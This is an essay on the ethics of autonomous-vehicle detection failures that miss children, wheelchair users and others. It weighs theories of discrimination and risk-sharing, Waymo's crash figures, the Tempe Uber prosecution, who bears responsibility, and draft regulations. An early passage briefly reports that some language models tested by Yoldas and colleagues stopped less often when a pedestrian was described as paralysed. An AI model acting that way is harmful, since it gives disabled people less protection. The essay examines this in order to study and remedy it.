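The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts by defining discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait she has. In direct discrimination, the decision-maker has the trait in mind. In indirect discrimination, which lawyers often call disparate impact, a neutral rule disadvantages people with the trait more than others. The entry's example is an employer who fires everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches, and therefore many more women than men.

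A detector that misses anything that looks small in the image closely resembles the height rule, because it has no category for children, yet the people it misses are mostly children. Some of the language models that Yoldas and colleagues tested are closer to direct discrimination, because they stopped less often when the pedestrian was described as paralysed.

Whether a car missed a child because she was a child can depend on which adult she is compared with. If size explains the whole gap in detection, an adult of normal height would have been easier to detect, but an adult as short as the child would not. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that choosing what to hold constant in such a test already takes a position on what counts as discrimination. Engineers can therefore learn what to repair by comparing children with adults who look equally tall in the image, but this comparison can't settle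 whether the system discriminates against children.

There are several accounts of what makes discrimination wrong, and they lead to different judgments about the same software. For example, two companies might release identical detectors that miss many wheelchair users. Company A tested for this problem, found it and worked hard to fix it without success, while Company B never tested for it.

Benjamin Eidelson argues that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, which means it fails to give a person's interests their proper weight in deciding what to do. This requires no hostility. A detector doesn't weigh interests, so his account applies to the company's decisions. By that standard, Company B disrespected wheelchair users, while Company A apparently didn't. Sophia Moreau similarly treats indirect discrimination as a kind of negligence. A wheelchair user might reply that both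 cars are equally likely to hit her. T. M. Scanlon holds that the reasons behind an act don't normally decide whether it is permissible, although he allows exceptions for discrimination.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen instead judges discrimination by the harm it does, and gives more weight to harm to people who are already badly off. On this view, the two releases are equally bad. A standard objection is that one employer or landlord contributes too little to a group's disadvantage to matter, but this is less convincing for a company with thousands of cars on the road. A better objection is that discrimination can be wrong without doing any harm, as when a sexist boss fires a woman who immediately finds a better job.

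Deborah Hellman argues that direct discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on its public meaning and on the power of whoever does it. A missed detection rarely has a public meaning. Hellman argues that indirect discrimination is wrong when it compounds an earlier injustice. If high kerbs and broken pavements have kept wheelchair users off the streets, they will rarely appear in street footage, and a detector trained on that footage then makes the same streets more dangerous for them. This second explanation fits disability well, but it hardly applies when a detector misses someone because of their jacket.

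The disagreement is mostly about Company A. A company that knows about a gap and a cheap way to fix it, but does nothing, fails to weigh people's interests properly and causes avoidable harm. If the affected group has suffered injustice before, the company also compounds that injustice.

### Fair shares of risk

One could also ask how risk should be shared without using the word "discrimination". Adding up expected injuries isn't enough to answer this. The encyclopedia's entry on risk compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so anyone who only minimises the total must endanger the one person, which many people find unfair.

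Hansson proposes a fair exchange of risks, in which a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, I may endanger you by driving if you may endanger me in the same way, and the exchange can also involve different kinds of risk and benefit. Hansson adds that such a system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. A wheelchair user who can't drive gets less out of the usual exchange between drivers. A driverless taxi would give her almost nothing in return for the risk unless it had a ramp.

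Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that fairness requires firms to program cars to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing the total number of injuries and deaths is such a reason and takes priority over equality, so the principle never requires a firm to injure more people to make the risks more equal. It does rule out programming cars to systematically favor their own occupants, particularly while only the wealthy can afford such cars. Pedestrians may be entitled to bear less than an equal share of the risk, because they hardly endanger anyone.

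Berkey writes about how cars should behave when a crash is likely, but the principle also applies to detection. Raising the confidence threshold gives passengers a smoother ride by reducing false alarms, but it also makes the car miss more pedestrians, especially people standing still. On Berkey's principle, a company couldn't justify a higher threshold by comfort alone. It would need to show that reducing false alarms prevented more injuries, such as those from rear-end crashes, than the extra misses caused.

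Bracanović (2024), in *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, reaches a similar view of pedestrians from a different principle, that burdens should fall on those who benefit, in this case the passengers. Bracanović also rejects programming cars to choose whom to hit by personal traits, because that would be discriminatory. That objection doesn't apply to recording age or disability in a test, because the purpose is to find out whom the detector misses.

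One part of Berkey's argument applies poorly to perception failures. Berkey thinks no firm should be the first to sell cars that favour their occupants, but that once one firm does, it is probably permissible for others to follow, because buyers would get such cars anyway. A company that fixes a blind spot in its own cars, however, makes the streets safer whatever its rivals do, so their failings don't excuse leaving it unfixed.

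### Fleets that act alike

The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that when vehicles run identical code, many small decisions that are each defensible can add up to a lasting transfer of risk to certain people, even if nobody intends it. This may happen even when companies don't share code, because learning systems with similar goals and surroundings can arrive at the same behaviour.

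One of Liu's examples, taken from the philosopher Patrick Lin, is a car that can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists. If it minimises expected injury, it hits the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. This may be defensible as a single choice, but as a rule for a whole fleet it penalises everyone who wears a helmet.

Liu doubts that the law would recognise such patterns as discrimination, partly because American constitutional cases require proof of intent. This may be too pessimistic, since many countries prohibit rules like the height limit whatever the employer intended. But those prohibitions mainly cover areas such as jobs, housing and services, and it is less clear what protection they offer a pedestrian.

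Liu shows why looking at one decision at a time isn't enough, but gives no rule for when a skewed total becomes a wrong. That depends partly on the sizes of the risks.

### Four systems compared

Suppose a city can choose between human drivers and three automated systems, all at the same cost. One group makes up 90% of pedestrians and another makes up the remaining 10%, and members of both cross equally often. The figures are invented injury rates per million crossings.

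| | Larger group (90%) | Smaller group (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| System X | 2 | 9 | 2.7 |
| System Y | 2 | 12 | 3.0 |
| System Z | 5 | 5 | 5 |

System X beats human drivers for everyone, but its benefits go almost entirely to the larger group. System Y is nearly as good on average and makes the smaller group worse off than it is now. The best choice depends on what the city cares about:

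| Aim | Best of the four | If only Y and human drivers were available |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest injuries | X | Y |
| Fewest injuries, then equality (Berkey) | X | Y |
| Everyone gains from the change (part of Hansson's condition) | X or Z | Human drivers |
| Lowest risk for the worst-off group | Z | Human drivers |
| Equality and nothing else | Z or human drivers | Human drivers |
| Smallest loss for any one person | Z | Y |
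| Extra weight for the smaller group (Lippert-Rasmussen) | X, unless the weight is above 6.75 | Y, unless the weight is above 36 |

A good reason not to care about equality alone is that we would then have to rate human drivers as highly as Z, although they injure twice as many people as Z does in each group.

The row on the smallest loss compares people one at a time. Each member of the smaller group faces 4 more injuries per million crossings under X than under Z, while each member of the larger group faces 3 more under Z than under X. The larger individual loss comes from choosing X, so the method favours Z. It also favours Y over human drivers, because keeping human drivers would mean 8 more injuries per million crossings for each member of the larger group, while switching to Y would mean only 2 more for each member of the smaller group.

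If each injury in the smaller group is given a weight of w, X scores 1.8 + 0.9w and Z scores 4.5 + 0.5w. The scores are equal when w is 6.75, because moving from X to Z causes almost seven injuries in the larger group for every one it prevents in the smaller group. Some extra concern for people who are already badly off is reasonable, but a factor of seven is a lot, so X seems the better choice. Hansson's requirement that the whole arrangement be equitable might still make Z the better choice.

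These numbers aren't enough to rank the systems on Eidelson's or Hellman's account. For Eidelson's, we would need to know how the company dealt with the gap in X, and for Hellman's, who is in the smaller group. Liu's argument gives another reason to watch X closely, since one fault in one program might cause all of X's injuries in the smaller group, which occur at a rate of 9 per million.

The example also leaves out the possibility of improving X. Suppose a modest repair would reduce its 9 to 4 and leave its 2 unchanged. A company that knew this and kept selling X without the repair would wrong the smaller group, even though X is safer for them than human drivers. That group would be in the same position as the tenants without a smoke alarm.

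### "Physics has no prejudice"

A child reflects less light and returns fewer laser points than an adult. One objection is that nobody decided this, so nobody can have wronged the child.

Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that such failures come from design decisions, including treating disabled people as "edge cases". One of Moura's examples is a woman who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. When a researcher tested a model with images of her, it failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive on through the junction. Moura describes this evidence as anecdotal, and a single test can't show how common the problem is. But physical limits on sensing are a poor explanation for the failure, since a person moving backwards in a wheelchair is still visible.

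Moura goes too far in denying that some people are harder to detect. Children are harder to detect because they are small. But physics limits only the distance at which a given camera can detect a child, and the company chooses both the camera and the car's speed. If the detector finds a child only at 25 metres on a wet road, the car can stop in time from 31 km/h but not from 48 km/h. Whether the company should have slowed the car to 31 km/h depends on whether that would have been a reasonable burden, not on physics.

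### "Human drivers are biased too"

Human drivers also treat pedestrians unequally, as the longer waits of Black pedestrians at American crossings show. It would make no sense to ban an automated system for a racial disparity smaller than that of the drivers it replaces.

A system has to be less biased than human drivers, but meeting that standard doesn't show that the company has done enough. A company can measure its system's gap on a test track and then remove it from every car with one update. Nobody can do that with a million drivers, so the premise about reasonable cost will hold more often for a company than for the driving public. A blind spot is also the same in every car of the fleet, while human failings vary from driver to driver.

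### "A system that saves lives should not wait"

This objection has the best evidence behind it. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five US urban areas. Waymo compares the resulting crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
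|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The injury estimate for human drivers accounts for the 32% of injury crashes that US drivers are thought not to report. Without that adjustment, the reduction for all injuries would still be about 74%.

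Independent figures also show fewer crashes for Waymo, but the reduction is smaller. The IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. The choice of comparison seems to matter most in San Francisco, where Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, larger than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The two analyses may count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts its human estimate to give more weight to the busier parts of the city where its cars do most of their driving.

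The results also apply only to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limitation that analysts raised in Quartz (2026), and none of the five areas gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a careful driver's record. Even so, a reduction of this size is very unlikely to be an artefact.

None of this shows who benefits. Waymo breaks its results down by city, severity and type of crash. The crash types separate pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but there is no breakdown by the victim's age, skin tone, disability or clothing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares driverless crashes with human ones, also sorts crashes by type.

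The totals do limit how badly any one group can have fared. Even if all 7 injury crashes involved the same group, that group would still be better off if it would have been in more than 7 of the 93 crashes expected under human drivers. So, leaving chance aside, Waymo can't have been like System Y for any group with more than about 8% of pedestrian injuries. (Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the limit is 11%.) For smaller groups, it could have been. Suppose wheelchair users would have been in 1 of the 93 crashes but were in 2 of Waymo's 7. Their risk would have doubled while the total for pedestrians still fell by 93%. There is no sign that this has happened, but it wouldn't show in the published figures.

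Waymo cites research by the RAND Corporation, which found that releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than holding them back until they are much safer. The four-system example shows why. Suppose a company delays X until it has repaired the gap, which lowers the average from 2.7 to 2.2. Compared with releasing X at once, each month of delay adds 7.3 injuries per million crossings, while each month with the repaired system prevents only 0.5, so one month's delay would take more than 14 months to make up. The smaller group would gain from the delay if the company otherwise never repaired X, because its members would have 1 more injury per million crossings during each month of waiting but 5 fewer during each month with the repaired system. But if the company could release X at once and finish the repair just as soon, waiting would only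 add injuries in both groups.

The objection is therefore right that the company should release X, but that doesn't mean the company may leave X as it is. It can run the system and repair it at the same time, so the good average doesn't justify delaying the repair. Berkey makes a similar reply to the claim that cars favouring their occupants still make everyone safer. Accepting such cars would be better than keeping the present situation if those were the only two options, but firms seldom have so few.

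System Y is harder to judge. Per million crossings by the whole population, it prevents 7.2 injuries in the larger group and causes 0.2 more in the smaller one. If nothing better were available, it would be hard to defend rejecting a system that prevents 36 injuries for each one it adds. But the smaller group would then bear an extra risk for the benefit of others, without having agreed to it. They would have a strong claim to the next repair and to compensation in the meantime, and a company that cited only its average across both groups would be ignoring that claim.

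### A child, a roadworker, a parked car and a cat

A car on a wet road detects a child later than it would detect an adult. The company could foresee this, because studies have repeatedly found that detectors miss more children than adults, and it could make its cars drive more slowly near schools with little inconvenience. The child can't consent to the risk, and because she doesn't drive, she gains less than drivers do in return for bearing it. Although everyone is a child for a while, the risk doesn't even out over a lifetime for a child who dies, so age shouldn't be treated as a special case on that ground. If the company hasn't taken such easy precautions, it wrongs her, whether or not the difference in detection counts as discrimination.

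A roadworker wears reflective strips because his employer requires them. In Kidd and Spivey's night tests, two of three cars never slowed for a mannequin wearing such strips. The argument from foreseeable and avoidable risk covers the roadworker. Roadworkers aren't a group with a history of exclusion, so Hellman's idea of compounded injustice doesn't cover him, and Lippert-Rasmussen's concern for the badly off may not either. Like the motorcyclist with the helmet, he is worse protected because he took a precaution.

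Much depends on whether a human is driving. In those cars, emergency braking was a backup for a human driver, and the strips help a human driver notice him. Unless drivers come to rely on the system, he is no worse off than if the cars had no automatic braking, and his complaint is that he lacks a protection that others get. If a driverless car had the same weakness and no other sensor to make up for it, the strips would put him in danger, as with the smaller group under System Y. The cost of the repair is also unclear, because the fault might lie in the camera or in the training. But since the results were published, a carmaker can no longer say that it couldn't have foreseen the problem.

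Damaging a parked car can wrong its owner, because Hansson's right covers property as well as health. The main difference from injury is that money can often put property damage right. If a driverless taxi scrapes a door and the company promptly pays for the repair and a hire car, the owner has little left to complain about. Such damage also seems to be getting rarer. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That figure is also a total, so it doesn't show whose property the cars hit.

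Damage to property wrongs its owner when the company could cheaply have prevented it and payment doesn't make up for the loss. A street vendor whose cart is wrecked loses her income until she can replace it, and perhaps her customers too. A wheelchair is legally property, but someone who depends on one can't leave the house without it. Even prompt payment may not be enough if a company knows that its cars keep hitting carts and treats the claims as a running cost. Similarly, a neighbour who takes your car every week without asking wrongs you even if they always leave the full rental price.

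A cat under a parked taxi has interests, since it can suffer and die. Whether a company can wrong a cat depends on the moral status of animals, which philosophers dispute. The encyclopedia's entry on discrimination describes two scientists who perform the same painful experiments on animals, one believing that animals matter less than people and the other that they matter equally. If animals do have equal status, then on Eidelson's account both scientists show disrespect, because neither gives the animals' interests equal weight. Someone who thinks animals have a lower status can still accept that their pain matters, and that a company should fit a cheap sensor under the car if cats are known to shelter there.

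If the cat has an owner, the company may also wrong the owner, and paying for another cat won't make up for it. If the cat is a stray, nobody has lost property, and only the cat could be wronged.

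## Who is responsible for a known blind spot

Responsibility for a blind spot depends on who knew about it, who should have known, and who could have acted on it. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator in the driver's seat but not Uber, which had designed the software, limited the car's braking and employed her.

### What a company knew or should have known

A company isn't to blame for a failure that nobody could have foreseen, though it may still have to pay for the harm. European product-liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, but most European countries excuse a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

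Other failures would have shown up in an ordinary test, and a company that skipped the test chose not to know. If a company does test, finds a problem and keeps running the cars unchanged, it has decided to expose certain people to a risk it knows about.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for how much care people owe each other. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

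B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose a blind spot for wheelchair users, if it exists, would cause $10 million worth of injuries in the coming year, and a repair would cost $1 million (all these figures are invented).

| What the company has | Chance that the blind spot exists | Expected harm in a year | Does the formula require the repair? |
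|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence either way | 5% | $0.5 million | No |
| One near miss with a wheelchair user | 34% | $3.4 million | Yes |
| A clearly failed test | Nearly 100% | Nearly $10 million | Yes |

The second row assumes such a near miss is ten times as likely if the blind spot exists as if it doesn't. In the first row, a repair would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent, but a test would not. If the test costs $50,000 and has a 5% chance of leading to the repair, the expected total cost is $100,000, a fifth of the expected harm. So the company should test before it has any sign of a fault, and it can't defend itself later by saying it had no results.

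The formula adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. If the city had a twentieth as many wheelchair users, a blind spot that the company was certain about would cause $500,000 worth of injuries a year, and the formula would no longer require the repair, at least over one year. Each wheelchair user would be in as much danger as before. The formula is therefore better at showing that a company did too little than that it did enough.

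### What counts as notice

Lawyers use "notice" for information that should prompt someone to investigate or act. A company's own test results are the clearest kind, because they concern its own product, and outside tests of a named model are nearly as clear. Since Kidd and Spivey published their results, Honda and Mazda have had notice that two of their cars did not brake for reflective strips.

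Audits of research detectors are weaker evidence. The finding that these detectors miss children more often than adults doesn't prove that any particular car does, but it gives every carmaker a reason to check. Even a mistaken audit can be a reason to check. The 2023 King's College London press release gave companies a reason to test for skin tone, and a company that tested and found no gap would have had nothing to fix.

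An earlier crash or recall counts as notice only of similar failures. Newsday (2023) recounts that a year before Herzberg's death, another Uber test car ended up on its side after a collision in Tempe. Police cited the other driver, and Uber could learn little from that crash about detecting pedestrians. Waymo's 2025 recall is different because both it and the incidents that followed concerned stopped school buses.

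Near misses are far more common than crashes, which should make them the best early warning. But if a car never detects a pedestrian, it doesn't brake or swerve, and its log may contain nothing unusual. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarizes responses to a British government call for evidence, in which some respondents wanted companies to have to report near misses but worried that the vehicles might not record all of them. Several industry respondents said that near-miss data were neither useful nor practical for judging these systems. A company that relies on its logs alone can miss the cases in which perception failed completely, so it also needs a way for pedestrians to complain and someone to compare their complaints with the recordings.

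### The prosecution after Tempe

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. On 4 March 2019, that county's attorney wrote that her office had reviewed the matter "for a charging decision only" (Polk, 2019). It had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to the letter as quoted in Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Polk recommended that police further investigate the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, according to Fortune. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, and the case returned to the first office, Phoenix New Times reported.

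In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday, the authorities said she was watching a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat and she was reading work messages on another phone. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

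Vasquez, the backup driver, can't blame the software alone, since an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But people stop watching a machine that nearly always works, which engineers call automation complacency. *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (BusinessLIVE, 2023) reports the NTSB's view that Uber's software "did not address" this problem. Uber knew that its software had limits, and it had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving. It relied on Vasquez to make up for both, although inattention was the failure it had most reason to expect from her.

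*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The operator in Tempe didn't need to respond instantly, but she did have to watch an empty road for hours, night after night, and whether anyone can do that without losing focus is a harder question. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

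Uber could still be responsible even though it was cleared of a crime. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and usually has to show a guilty state of mind, which is easier to do for one woman using her phone than for a company whose knowledge is spread over many engineers and managers. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil trial decided what duty it had owed her.

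### Dividing the responsibility

According to Newsday, the contributing factors listed by the NTSB include Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Shares of any compensation have to add up to a single sum, but one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. Vasquez's distraction, for example, doesn't make Uber's decisions any better.

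**The developer** chose the sensors, the training data and the confidence threshold, and often nobody else can change them. It can argue that it doesn't control how others use its product. If a supplier sells a detector for use in warehouses and a carmaker puts it in a taxi, most of the fault lies with the carmaker. A company that builds and runs the whole system, as Waymo does and Uber did, can't make that argument.

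**The fleet operator** decides where and when the vehicles operate, keeps the lenses clean and hears complaints first. It usually can't inspect the network, so it isn't to blame for a weakness that the developer hid. But it can choose not to send vehicles out, as Amazon could have done with the second drone in Tolleson.

When the developer and operator are different companies, each may wait for the other to act. The draft British rules in the consultation version of the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) would make one regulated body responsible for ensuring that an authorised vehicle stays safe enough to drive itself. A licensed operator would be responsible for problems during journeys without a driver.

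A supervising driver has accepted the duty to watch, and may be the only person who can prevent a particular crash. It is fair to blame her for looking away, but not for waiting a moment too long because of a blind spot nobody had told her about. If the car has braked for 999 pedestrians, she has good reason to expect it to brake for the next one. If she knew that it often fails to recognise people outside crosswalks, she could brake for them at once. Pilots have less excuse because they train on a particular aircraft, check one instrument against another and often have more time, but they too need to know a system's limits before they can allow for them.

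**The regulator** can compel every company to hand over data, and is sometimes the only body able to compare data across companies. Arizona allowed Uber to test on public roads, and Herzberg's family sued both the state and the city of Tempe. But a regulator usually knows less than the company, and some of the British respondents objected that officials would depend too much on safety arguments written by the manufacturers. Blaming the regulator could also lead a company to treat approval as proof that it has done enough, though approval is no defence if the company knew something the regulator didn't.

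**The person struck** sometimes contributes to a crash, as Herzberg did by crossing where she did. But investigators list contributing factors to prevent future crashes, not to assign responsibility. Uber could have foreseen that someone would cross that stretch, because pedestrians had done so before, but Herzberg couldn't have foreseen that a car would have trouble with a woman pushing a bicycle. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car that has no time to stop bears much of the responsibility, but such a crash isn't a perception failure.

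### Telling pedestrians to make themselves visible

The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng said that people should be told to be lawful and considerate around automated cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths but would now do so only if everyone else changed their behaviour. In *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) side mostly with Brooks. They argue that everyone on the road has some duty of care, but that it would be wrong for developers to make pedestrians primarily responsible for their own safety.

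They also consider a technical version of the same advice, in which cyclists and pedestrians carry electronic beacons. Beacons would work for a cyclist in the dark and might make up for a detector that finds some skin tones more easily than others. But they cost money, reveal the wearer's location, and require manufacturers to agree on a standard. Some people will forget theirs, and visitors won't have one.

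Borenstein and colleagues' most serious worry is that developers may come to depend on the beacons. Suppose a car misses 1% of pedestrians. Then 80% of people start to carry beacons, and the car misses only 0.1% of them. The developer uses the improvement to raise the camera's confidence threshold, which reduces phantom braking but makes the car miss 3% of people without beacons. The overall miss rate falls to 0.68%, so the average improves while the risk for everyone without a beacon triples. (These numbers are invented too.)

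Advice about clothing may be wrong for some cars, as with the reflective strips. Some people also can't change what makes them harder to detect, such as a child's height or a wheelchair user's seated position.

It is still worth recommending bicycle lights, because they help both human drivers and automated vehicles detect cyclists. A company that knows its cars have trouble detecting people in certain clothes should also say so, because an employer could then buy different ones. A warning that the taxis on her street may not detect her wheelchair at dusk is useful to a resident, but reading it doesn't mean she consents to the risk, since she still has to use the street to get home.

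### What public standards require

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published twenty rules in 2017. The best known forbids a car in an unavoidable crash to distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition. That rule is about choosing between victims, so it doesn't cover a detector that misses children when nobody designed it to. A rule that fits known blind spots better requires manufacturers and operators to keep monitoring the systems they have delivered and to improve them where technically possible and reasonable. The commission could only advise, but a 2021 German law includes a binding version of the rule on choosing between victims.

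In a 2020 report to the European Commission on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, a group of experts recommended that these vehicles should not put any category of road user, such as cyclists, at greater risk than conventional driving does. The group said cars might have to behave differently around some people to give them equal protection, and should adapt to vulnerable road users instead of requiring those users to adapt. This is close to the opposite of Ng's advice, though both are only recommendations.

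Britain has gone further towards a legal rule with its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. In the call for evidence from June to September 2025, 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Several respondents doubted that the vehicles would recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs. None of the 80 respondents in total was a disability group, which is a serious gap in the consultation.

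The government published a draft statement of ten principles in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS (2026). Under the sixth principle, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh mentions children, older adults and disabled people. Parliament has to approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the government expects the wider framework to be ready in the second half of 2027. Even then, the minister will have to pay "particular regard" to the principles when authorising a vehicle, which is a weaker duty than having to refuse one that falls short.

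Because the draft refers to an "increase," System Y from the earlier comparison, which made the smaller group worse off than under human drivers, would probably fail this test. System X would probably pass, even if a modest repair could have more than halved that group's injuries. The draft protects groups from becoming worse off more clearly than it protects them from gaining less than others.

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and repair it free of charge. The law defines safety as protection of the public against "unreasonable risk". In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a defect required more than a trivial number of failures, but that most of the wheels did not have to fail. Failures from misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen also counted. By that reasoning, a car could be defective if it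 regularly fails to detect a small group of pedestrians or can't cope with jaywalkers. No regulator seems to have tested this by ordering a recall because a car failed to detect some groups of people more often than others.

| Standard | On unequal protection | Binding? | Requires miss rates by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | No choosing between crash victims by personal traits | No, though a later law adopted a similar rule | No |
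| European expert report, 2020 | No category of road user at greater risk than before | No | No |
| Draft British principles, 2026 | No disproportionate increase in risk to any group | Not yet | No |
| US defect standard | No unreasonable risk to the public | Yes | No |

A UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Britain expects it to come into force early in 2027. Manufacturers will have to show that their systems are free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules rely more on safety management, written safety arguments and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Companies can therefore choose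 whether to measure miss rates by group. The drafters also discussed whether animals should count as road users, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting.

### Should companies have to publish miss rates by group?

Publishing test results would settle most arguments about who knew of a blind spot. A company that had published a high miss rate for seated pedestrians couldn't later claim it was unaware of the problem, and neither could the city that let it operate. At present the burden of proof tends to fall on the people who get hit, and Moura argues that it shouldn't. Crash statistics can't replace test results for this purpose. The British government rejected a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one, and measuring the risk to a group that makes up 1%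 of pedestrians would take about a hundred times as much driving as measuring it for pedestrians as a whole.

Companies have reasonable objections to a duty to publish figures. Some industry respondents in Britain feared that figures without context would mislead people, since each system works under different conditions. Small samples make the figures more misleading, and a wrong figure can keep circulating after it is corrected, as the skin-tone gap in the King's College press release did. The duty could also discourage companies from testing, unless the law requires the tests too.

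Comparing groups on real streets also raises a privacy problem, because someone has to record the race, age or disability of passersby who never agreed to it. Moura, who wants more disabled people in the data, warns that they are already under too much surveillance and that records of their disabilities could expose them to discrimination. The labels may be inaccurate too, since many disabilities aren't visible.

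A standard track test would avoid most of this. Testers could use mannequins of different heights and postures, and paid volunteers for the parts that involve no danger, so nobody would have to label a passer-by. Distinguishing a 5% miss rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence takes about 430 separate encounters per group, which is not much driving for a carmaker. Moura objects to synthetic data as a substitute for real disabled people, and a similar objection applies to mannequins, because they won't reproduce the woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. Volunteers who use their own wheelchairs would help, and Moura also wants disabled people to take part in the audits.

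The case for requiring disclosure is strongest for height, posture, clothing and mobility aids, because testers can vary these without guessing anything about a stranger. Each company should publish the miss rate for every group, not just the gap between groups, along with the number of encounters, the lighting and the distance at which the car responded. For race, the privacy risk is higher and the evidence of a gap is weaker, so testing with volunteers and reporting the results to the regulator first seems a better start than labeling people by race in street footage.

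## Diverse data as a remedy

When detectors miss people who seldom appear in the training data, developers can collect more examples of them, weight the existing examples more heavily, or generate synthetic ones. Some of these remedies have worked very well, but several published gains shrink under a fairer comparison, and some failures have causes that no training data can remove.

### Finding more of what is scarce

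Targeted collection means filming rare objects where they are common. If 1 pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a car that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day records about one wheelchair user a day. A volunteer who uses a wheelchair could provide hundreds of views in an afternoon, though they would all show the same person.

In *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025) describe traffic lights that stay green longer for people who need more time to cross. To train the detector, they mounted eight heat-sensing cameras at an intersection and labelled 11,196 images, with separate classes for groups including people with wheelchairs, crutches and pushchairs. They took roughly equal numbers of images in each season, because the temperature of the surroundings affects how clearly a body stands out. People without aids or loads still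 far outnumber the others in the images, because balancing the seasons doesn't change who uses the crossing.

A company with many cars on the road can search their recordings for rare cases. Software in the car saves a clip when a trigger fires, for example when camera and radar readings conflict, a detection flickers or the driver brakes hard. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, said in 2021 that the company had used 221 such triggers. Engineers can also use a model such as CLIP to find stored clips that match a phrase like "person in a wheelchair".

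Suppose the recordings show a million pedestrians, 1,000 of them in wheelchairs. A search that finds 90% of the wheelchair users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else returns about 10,900 clips, 900 of them correct. People then have to check about 12 clips for each wheelchair user they find, instead of 1,000. But a trigger that depends on the detector reporting low confidence won't flag someone the detector missed completely, so finding that person takes another sensor, another model or a complaint.

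More data helps only if the fault lies in recognition. Waymo told The Independent that it had met with Austin's school district and collected data on school-bus lights in various patterns and conditions. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 illegal passes by mid-January 2026. Recordings of lights can't repair the fault behind the recall, but they might help when a car needs a remote assistant to determine whether a bus's signals are active.

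### Giving scarce examples more weight

Developers can also rebalance the images they already have. Oversampling uses the scarce examples several times in each pass through the data, and undersampling leaves out some of the common ones. Ni and colleagues point out that oversampling can make a network memorise the scarce examples, while undersampling discards data.

They chose a version of focal loss, which weights each example by how badly the network currently does on it. In its basic form,

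focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

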